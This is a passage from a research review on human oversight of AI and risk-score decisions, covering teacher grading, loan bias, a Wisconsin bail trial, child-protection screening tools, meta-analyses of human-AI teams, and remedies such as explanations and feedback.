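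The AI label had a clear effect on harsh grading among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees, science teachers or those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so these differences could be partly due to chance. Still, a school would be unwise to assume that the teachers most confident with technology are the best at checking an AI's grades.

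Unlike in most real grading, the teachers had a list of which answers were right. Each reviewed only one exercise, with no consequences for a student. The researchers chose an obvious error to isolate the effect of the label. They note that ambiguity and time pressure could make teachers rely more on an AI or more on their own judgement.

### Unfairness that a single case does not reveal

A teacher with a list of correct answers can fix a grade without knowing anything about other students, but a loan officer who wants to correct an unfair score may need to know about hundreds of other applicants. Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, but the AI recommends refusing 30% of one group and 20% of the other. An officer who sees 50 applicants from each group will see about 15 recommended refusals in the first and ten in the second. Even if the AI treated both groups alike, chance would produce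 a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time. If the bank looked at 2,000 applicants from each group, it would find about 600 recommended refusals in the first and 400 in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

An officer who suspected the bias still might not know which decisions to change. If 20% is the right refusal rate for both groups, about ten of the first group's 15 refusals are justified and five are not. Reversing all 15 would approve about ten people who should not get a loan, and the files may not show which five the bias affected. The bank can correct the scoring system or change its thresholds, but an individual officer usually can't.

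According to Gaube and colleagues, people must be able to detect relevant cues to monitor successfully. With unfair recommendations, the most useful cue exists only in the combined record of many cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had unusually good information, because the generic AI's screen could show a minus sign beside "Italian" or "female". The nationality grades still influenced their choices, so making a bias visible doesn't necessarily stop people from acting on it.

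Overseers can also improve every unfair decision and still leave much of the unfairness in place. Suppose an AI marks one group of students three points too low and everyone else correctly. If teachers raise each of the affected grades by a point and a half and leave the others alone, the group's grades are still a point and a half too low. A school that measured only how often teachers corrected the unfair grades would find that they did so every time.

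Software that compares cases could help an overseer. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that highlights potentially unfair outputs for the overseer to check. Its designers expect that experience with the monitor might even help people predict where the AI will be unfair. That would depend on people recognising when a warning is justified, and they could over-rely on the monitor just as they can on the AI.

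EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends clearer guidance on when to override an AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test these measures, but its results support monitoring the final decisions as well as the AI. German professionals remained biased against Italian applicants when they used the fair AI, which ignored nationality, so a bank that audited only the AI's recommendations could have missed that bias.

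## What have studies in courts and child protection agencies found?

Judges and social workers who see risk scores in real cases give them some weight but don't follow them closely, and the results vary. In a Wisconsin court, showing a judge the scores did not detectably change the accuracy of bail decisions. In a Colorado county, scores seem to have helped social workers protect children from serious harm. Most of this research measures the effect of giving people advice, and little of it shows whether they notice when the advice is wrong.

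### A bail experiment in Wisconsin

People arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin, soon appear before a judge, who sets the terms of their release before trial. The judge can release them on a signed promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or require them to deposit cash bail first. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county and Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab tested whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) improved this choice.

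The PSA gives each person two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. It awards points for age, current charge and criminal record. For example, slides by Imai and colleagues show that a 21-year-old with one earlier misdemeanour conviction and another charge pending would get six points for the risk of a new crime: three for the pending charge, two for being 22 or younger and one for the conviction. Six points convert to a score of 4. Separate rules turn the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. The judge also read a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, which the PSA does not consider.

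The judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. This was close to random assignment, because a clerk numbered the cases in order and nobody else knew which number was coming next.

Published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge could not see the recommendation and in 24.5% when the judge could. The advice had some influence, but most of the agreement would have happened without it. When the recommendation and the decision differed, the recommendation was usually harsher. The judge required cash bail about equally often with the PSA (25.6%) and without it (25.2%).

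### Scoring decisions when half the answers are missing

If the judge releases someone on a signature bond, the court finds out whether they commit a new crime. But if the judge requires cash bail and the person stays in jail, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Even someone who pays bail might have behaved differently with no money at stake. This is the same selective labels problem that a bank has with the applicants it refused.

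Imai and colleagues define a right decision by what the person would do on a signature bond. The judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is a mistaken release, meaning a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a crime. The other is unnecessary bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The court can count mistaken releases but not unnecessary bail. These counts come from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*:

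| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (mistaken release) | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime (right decision) | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail (right or unnecessary) | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

Without the PSA, anything from none to all of the 238 bail decisions could have been unnecessary, so the judge's overall error rate could have been anywhere from 22% to 48%. Yet researchers can still estimate how much the PSA changed that rate. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond receives either a signature bond, which is right, or unnecessary bail. Because chance decided when the judge saw the PSA, such people should make up the same share of both groups, apart from luck:

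right signature bonds + unnecessary bail = the same share in both groups

The share of correct signature bonds was 0.67 percentage points higher with the PSA, so the share of unnecessary bail must have been 0.67 points lower. The share of mistaken releases was also 1.07 points lower, so the PSA reduced wrong decisions by an estimated 1.74 points. This simple estimate has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, so the PSA could have made decisions moderately better or somewhat worse.

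This comparison needs no guess about the missing outcomes, though it still has sampling error. It assumes that chance decides in which cases the judge sees the advice. It also assumes that the trial is single-blind, so that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This may not have held perfectly in Dane County, because lawyers on both sides could also see the PSA and might have told defendants about it. The comparison further assumes that cases don't affect one another, which the researchers made more plausible by using only each person's first case in the trial.

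Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA never made the decision, though the researchers know what it recommended in every case. Cases in which the judge agreed with the recommendation don't affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. If the judge gave a signature bond when the PSA had recommended bail, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. But nobody can tell which was right if the judge required bail when the PSA had recommended a signature bond.

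There were 70 such cases among the 948 in which the judge saw the PSA, or 7.4%. If all 70 people would have stayed out of trouble, the PSA was right each time and the judge was wrong. If none would have, the reverse is true. Because nobody knows how many would have, researchers can only calculate a range for the difference between the two error rates, and that range can be up to 14.8 percentage points wide. If the whole range is above or below zero, they still know which did better.

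### Accuracy, harshness and race in the bail experiment

Imai and colleagues applied this method to slightly updated data and adjusted for defendants' age, sex, race and criminal record. Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the overall error rate, the share of mistaken releases or the share of unnecessary bail. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and for white, non-white, male and female defendants separately. They also found no sign that seeing the PSA helped the judge override it in the right cases.

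Following the PSA alone would have led to harsher decisions than the judge's, with more unnecessary bail. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. For the other outcomes, the comparison depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge when unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release, and for violent crime when it is at least 0.35 times as bad. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favoured the PSA alone, though at many ratios it favoured neither.

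The extra harshness was greatest for non-white defendants, even though the PSA does not use race as an input. For them, the PSA alone had a significantly higher error rate than the judge for new crimes and violent crimes. For white defendants, the results for missed court dates and new crimes were unclear. Showing the judge the PSA had little effect on racial differences in bail decisions, so the judge seems to have prevented this harshness from reaching defendants. The earlier analysis found weak evidence that showing the PSA widened the gap between men and women, by making the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

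This court did fairly well by the two benchmarks for oversight. The judge with the PSA imposed less unnecessary bail than the PSA alone would have, and did not do detectably worse than the judge without the PSA. But the judge was already better than the PSA before seeing its advice, so this doesn't show any particular skill at spotting its mistakes. The experiment directly tests the effect of giving advice, and tests oversight only through the less certain comparison with the PSA alone.

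Imai and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to decide each case. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The comparison provides little evidence about more recent models, and the judge had information that Llama 3 did not, such as the police officer's account.

### Why better bail decisions might not reduce crime

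The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the definition of a right decision. Whether a decision counts as right depends on whether the person would commit a crime on a signature bond, but not on whether cash bail would prevent it. If the person would commit the crime either way, cash bail counts as the right decision even though it doesn't prevent the crime.

This may describe most of the bail decisions that count as right. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under both.

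The final results also show a clearer effect on decisions than the interim data did. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was visible, compared with 58% when it was hidden. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in bail of $500 or less. But 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the PSA was visible and 27% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

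Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely explanations: bail rarely deterred people, and the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. If they are right about bail, the crime rate would hardly change even if a judge corrected every bad recommendation. The crime rate would then be a poor measure of oversight, and researchers would need to look at the decisions themselves.

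Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### Earlier research on judges and risk scores

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how Virginia judges used risk scores in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants, despite their high risk scores.

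A judge may consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old, and a risk score does not measure blame. If an experiment scored these judges only on reoffending, this leniency would look like a series of mistaken overrides, but the judges would be held to a goal they did not fully share. The study was not a randomised trial. It mainly shows how advice affected sentences. It also describes how judges departed from the scores, but does not establish which departures were right.

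Ben Green and Yiling Chen avoided the selective labels problem in an online experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), by using the cases of past defendants whom courts had released. Participants read a short profile of each defendant and predicted whether that person would be arrested again or miss court. People who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score also tended to raise their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

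This experiment tests oversight more directly than the Dane County trial does because it includes both baselines. But its participants were members of the public making predictions about people they would never meet. The Dane County judge, who did better than the PSA, had legal experience and extra information about each case.

### Call screeners whose tool showed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault gave child protection workers incorrect scores. These workers screen calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. The tool shows one score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the predicted risk of placement is 18 or higher, workers need a supervisor's approval to decide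 against investigating.

The fault made the software read some items in families' records as zero. Most of the scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

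When the score on the screen was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the others. They investigated the most serious reports about as often when the tool understated the risk of placement by more than 12 points as when it showed the risk correctly. Screeners were less consistent when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, compared with 66% of all reports with that mark. Below the top range of scores, they did not clearly investigate reports less often when the score was too high.

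The screeners had paid some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that belonged in its top category, up from 58% before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The additional investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the families for services when the score was lower than it should have been, compared with 15% when it was not.

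This is a natural experiment, because the fault was accidental and the researchers did not choose which reports it affected. Unlike the Wisconsin trial, it is a study of oversight itself, because it looks at how people respond to wrong output. But it can't show how much the wrong scores changed decisions. Families whose scores should have been higher also had more worrying records, which the screeners could still read correctly in another system, so even a screener who never looked at the score would have investigated those families more often. Randomly assigning right and wrong scores would have avoided this, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical with real reports of child abuse.

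The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. They show what the tool should have displayed, which is not necessarily the child's true risk. Some used information that changed after the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. If that information came from an investigation, the screener's decision to investigate could have helped produce a score that matched that decision. The researchers thought such changes probably affected the scores less than the fault did.

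Like the doctors in the heart-sound experiment, the screeners may have overridden many errors without realising that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. The researchers also note that the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and that people hired later might be less able to work without it.

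### A randomised trial with social workers in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree on which to investigate. For a random half of the households, the software showed them a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. It hid the score for the other households.

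The score drew mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and used nothing from the new report. The teams had the new report, so they always had important information that the tool lacked. They recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The selective labels problem is different here because child protection records mostly show harm that someone reported or investigated. Grimon and Mills instead used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not a social worker visited them. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm.

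Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 to about 0.13 per child (p = 0.07). The share of children in the worst 1% for harm fell by 60%, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They had registered the six measures before the trial, but not the way they combined them. All six improved, but none was significant at the usual 5% level by itself. So the evidence that children benefited is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

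The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. When the score was available, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, although this difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries more often among the children they visited, in about 11% of cases instead of 6%.

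The teams' notes may help explain this. When teams had the score, they mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time somewhat more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, the workers could concentrate on what was new. If so, measuring how often people follow an AI would have missed most of the benefit.

The results on race are less certain. In the group without scores, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and with the scores this gap largely disappeared. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The gaps in hospital-recorded harm between Black and other children, and between poorer and richer ones, also seemed to shrink, but this could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant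 reduction in such gaps, but the researchers later traced that result to a problem with a statistical command.

This trial tests the effect of giving advice. The tool did not explicitly recommend whether to investigate, so the teams had no right or wrong recommendations to accept or reject. Grimon and Mills tried to estimate what human oversight added by calculating what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Nobody knows how those children would have fared if they had been chosen by score, so the researchers made assumptions that favoured the tool. They assumed, for example, that children whom the workers had investigated, but who would not have been chosen by score, would have been no worse off without a visit.

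Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams with the score did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. These comparisons favour keeping people in charge, but the tool alone is a fairly weak alternative to compare them with. It has no information about the new report, so it would dismiss a clear allegation of abuse whenever the family had no troubling history.

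## Does a human overseer help when the AI is already more accurate?

A human overseer usually doesn't help when the AI is already more accurate, if the goal is the highest average accuracy. Across many experiments, people who see the advice of a more accurate AI tend to do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. They reject too much of its good advice and catch too few of its mistakes. An overseer might still be worth having for failures too rare to affect an average, but experiments have hardly tested this.

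### Results pooled from many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, which gave 370 effects. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

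| Human and AI together, compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – where humans were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

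The last two rows matter most for oversight. People and AI together were more accurate than either alone when people were better than the AI, but a good deal less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. One experiment in the review shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

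Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but identifying birds and detecting fake reviews differ in other ways too. A person may notice a feature in a bird photograph that the AI missed, but may find nothing in a fake review that would help them correct the AI.

The comparison with "the better of human or AI" is also slightly too demanding. A bank has to choose between its officers and its AI in advance, whereas the researchers could see afterwards which had performed better, and when the two are close, the difference is partly luck. But this can't explain a loss as large as −0.54. The effects also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

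Most of the AI systems in the review were simple by current standards, and few were generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the loss was disappearing.

A newer synthesis by the same team suggests that the pattern also holds for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments and pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). Only 171 effects, from 54 experiments, allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and there the combination again did worse (−0.35). Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

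The agents may have missed or misread some studies. A second AI checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong figures. The synthesis covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Mistakes that people and the AI share

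A less accurate person can still improve on an AI if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI gets ten of 100 loan applications wrong and an officer gets 20 wrong. If the officer's 20 include all ten of the AI's, the officer can't correct any of them. If they include only two, the officer could in principle correct the other eight. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on this overlap and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompting the models to make mistakes that differ from people's helped little.

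Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared human and AI answers to questions about general knowledge, science, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority answer of several online participants was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew whom to believe could have reached about 78%. The researchers used confidence ratings to choose between the two answers and reached 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in spotting its errors.

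People then saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong. People were mostly accepting good advice rather than catching errors. Many questions required expert knowledge the participants lacked, so specialists might have caught more errors.

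Weak overseers don't always make a team less accurate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who could answer only about a third of the questions alone worked with AIs, and these teams got 81.7% right. Choosing the best AI answer to each question in hindsight would have given about 75%, so the teams must sometimes have been right when all their AIs were wrong. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses. People may have benefited from comparing two answers, which a loan officer with a single credit score can't do.

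### The power to adjust a recommendation

Even people who know little about a task often change an AI's recommendation if they can. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, with details such as family background and favourite subject, and chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's.

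Participants who chose the model were bound by one of two rules: 108 were randomly assigned to submit its estimate unchanged, and the other 184 could adjust it. In the first group, people chose the model 66% of the time. The freedom to adjust raised this by seven percentage points, so oversight can make people more willing to use an algorithm. That freedom also made people more confident in their predictions, but the predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for unchanged estimates (p = 0.04).

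Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving them. But they adjusted the least accurate quarter slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed as an "emergency brake".

That conclusion may be too harsh on the participants. The model's estimate was far off when a student had done unexpectedly well or badly for their profile. Participants saw only the profile, and no overseer could reliably have spotted those errors from it. The experiment does show that people without extra information can't be expected to improve on a model, but will try to anyway. A loan officer who can call the applicant for more information is in a better position.

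In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people feel this urge to intervene because they want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, and because they underestimate the AI even when they have seen figures on its accuracy. If so, telling overseers that the law relies on them to catch errors could lead them to make more unnecessary changes.

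### Whether better AI makes people careless

A more accurate AI gives its overseer less reason to check it. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes this with a simple model. A recruiter can accept the AI's advice about a candidate or make an effort that reveals the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort costs *C*, the recruiter will check only when

probability that the AI is wrong > *C*

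Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the AI is right 85% of the time on every candidate, the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, the recruiter checks nobody and gets 5% of decisions wrong. The better AI leads to worse decisions but gives the recruiter a higher average payoff, 0.95 instead of 0.90 after the cost of checking. In the full model, the AI's confidence varies between candidates, and greater precision reduces the share of candidates worth checking. The recruiter's decisions are therefore perfectly accurate with a useless AI or a perfect one, and less accurate in between.

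To test this, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each. The résumés described real people who had taken an international maths test, and the recruiters had to decide whom to interview on maths ability alone. They worked either with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Everyone knew how accurate their AI was, and they practised on 12 résumés, eight of them with the AI, before the 32 that counted.

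Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75%-accurate AI and spent less time on each résumé. They also scored significantly lower on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They were right less often too, but this difference was less clear. Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from the more experienced recruiters.

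Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One AI had performed "very well", made "a few" mistakes and left its developers "very pleased", while the other had performed "well", made "some" mistakes and left them "pleased". The accuracy figures differed too, so the experiment can't show whether people relaxed because of the figure, the praise or the AI's actual performance. Participants would have learned little about that performance from the eight practice résumés, since the better AI would make about one mistake and the weaker one about two. If the praise made people relax, a company could keep the better AI and praise it less. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy again, but is more optimistic about the difference in effort.

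By Collins's reading of the results, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without an AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, which was itself right 85% of the time. These figures fit the model badly. In the model, effort reveals the truth, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Those with the better AI lost more than ten points by departing from its advice, and would have done better to check less and follow it more. Recruiters with the weaker AI also spent longer on each résumé than those with no AI, whereas the model predicts that any useful AI reduces effort. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people work less when they believe an AI is better, but little evidence that working less kept them from matching its accuracy.

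### Choosing which cases to automate

Instead of asking a person to review everything, an organisation can let the AI decide some cases alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to choose them and tested it on fact-checking. For each statement, the AI gives a probability *x* that it is true. The probabilities must be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the statements rated at 80% are in fact true. An AI that picks the more likely answer is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers measure how often people are right when they see the same probability, and call this *V*(*x*). The rule is to automate a case if

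max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

and otherwise to send it to a person. Nobody has to know why people respond as they do, only how often they end up right.

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw the probability that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, gave of each statement being true. They could also search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so asking them was useful. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they did worse than the AI, even though they could see its probability.

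The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which other cases they get or how the AI arrived at that probability. To check this, the researchers used results from the first stage to predict how other arrangements would perform, then tested those arrangements on new participants. All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
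|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Both people and the AI contributed, but almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases between them. Showing people the AI's probability in the cases they kept made no detectable difference. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation across studies.

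People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. This did little harm, because they mostly saved effort where the AI was likely to be right. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting them to weigh the AI's input properly would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight but judged their own evidence fairly well.

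Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that judged 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. Their rule would send people 13.9% of statements and be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, compared with 45.5% and 2.3 points with GPT-4o. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They also depend on official answers that are sometimes wrong or ambiguous, as the researchers found for 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors they checked.

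A bank could use the same method only if its AI's confidence was informative, and GPT-5-mini's was not in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The selective labels problem would also make it hard to check the AI's calibration for refused applicants.

Another arrangement avoids relying on the AI's confidence. In *Beyond AI advice*, a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. This did better than showing people the AI's advice, except when people were no more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, each person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least two of the three will then be right in

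0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.1 × 0.8² = 92.8%

of cases, which beats the AI. With people who are right 70% of the time, the result is 86.8%, which doesn't. The people must be right more than 75% of the time to improve on a 90% AI, and more than about 91% of the time to improve on a 99% AI. Shared mistakes would raise the bar further.

### Removing the reviewer or keeping one for rare failures

Collins concludes that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks like the résumé screening. By his figures, recruiters with the better AI made about 106 more wrong decisions per 1,000 than the AI would have made alone. On this view, a reviewer who lowers accuracy harms the people affected by the decisions, even if the review seems reassuring. In-Mind replies that removing people is often ethically unacceptable and would give up any chance of doing better than the AI. The second objection matters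 only if someone finds a way for people to improve on the AI's accuracy.

A stronger reason to keep reviewers is that average accuracy can obscure rare but serious errors. A slightly overpriced loan and a family's wrongful eviction each count as one error, and the average covers only the kinds of case in the test. A typical trial, with about 90 people making 28 decisions each, covers some 2,500 decisions. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 decisions would probably not appear in it.

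The heart-sound experiment gives a rough idea of how often an AI must fail for human review to be worthwhile. Doctors lowered accuracy from 90% to 81.5% when the AI worked well, but raised it from zero to 58.3% when the AI was always wrong. If these were the only two situations, review would improve average accuracy only if the AI failed completely in more than about 13% of cases. If each error during a failure did ten times as much harm as other errors, review would reduce total harm once such failures exceeded about 1.4% of cases. However, these doctors encountered the failure within 40 recordings, and they might have caught fewer errors after months of good advice.

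There is little direct evidence that people cope better than an AI with unfamiliar cases. Xu and colleagues argue that human judgement may be needed in new situations where an AI can't reliably tell what people want, but they didn't test this. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study in which people and AI together did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data. Dell’Acqua's results also suggest that the better an AI seems, the less closely people watch for its remaining failures.

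Automating the confident cases makes this problem worse. An AI that misreads a new type of payslip may still report high confidence, so the faulty decisions would never reach a person. A bank could guard against this by sending reviewers a random sample of the automated cases. Suppose reviewers recognise 40% of the AI's errors and check 300 such cases a month. If a fault made 2% of automated decisions wrong, the reviewers would have about a 91% chance of noticing at least one error in a month. If the fault affected only one decision in 10,000, the chance would be about 1%. Sampling can therefore reveal a widespread fault quickly, but it would almost never help an applicant harmed by a rare error.

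## Do explanations, feedback or a forced first judgement improve oversight?

Of the three remedies, feedback on how past decisions turned out has the best evidence of helping overseers use AI advice well, though the strongest test also paid people for accuracy. Explaining the AI's advice, or making people record their own judgement before they see it, often changes how much they follow the advice but has rarely made decisions more accurate overall. To show that a remedy helps people tell good advice from bad, and doesn't just make them reject more of both, a study has to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

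### Guessing dots with a biased algorithm

In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked 1,565 people in the United States to estimate the number of dots in an image. Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a new image, made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. Both guesses earned up to 15 cents, depending on how close they were.

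The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled up the average to the whole image. That works well if the dots are evenly spread, but the researchers packed them into the centre and let the algorithm sample only the sparse edges, so it greatly underestimated the total.

The researchers randomly divided 1,263 of the participants into four groups. One group saw an explanation, which marked the sampled areas on the image and described how the algorithm used them. An attentive person could work out from it that the estimate was too low, although the explanation didn't state this. Another group learned the true number of dots after each round. A third group received both, and a fourth received neither.

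| Help given | Reliance on the algorithm, compared with no help | Accuracy of final guesses, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Lower | No better, possibly worse |
| True answer after each round | Slightly lower | Better |
| Both | Lowest | No clear difference |

The explanation seems to have helped people see that the algorithm was biased, since they moved away from its estimates. But they had no better estimates to use instead, and in 13 of the 16 rounds the biased estimate was still more accurate on average than their guesses.

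Suppose an image has 2,000 dots, a participant first guesses 900 and the algorithm estimates 1,400. A participant who understands the flaw should answer above 1,400, while one who only trusts the algorithm less will stay nearer to 900 and do worse than someone who copies it. The researchers found no sign that people used the algorithm's estimate as a lower limit.

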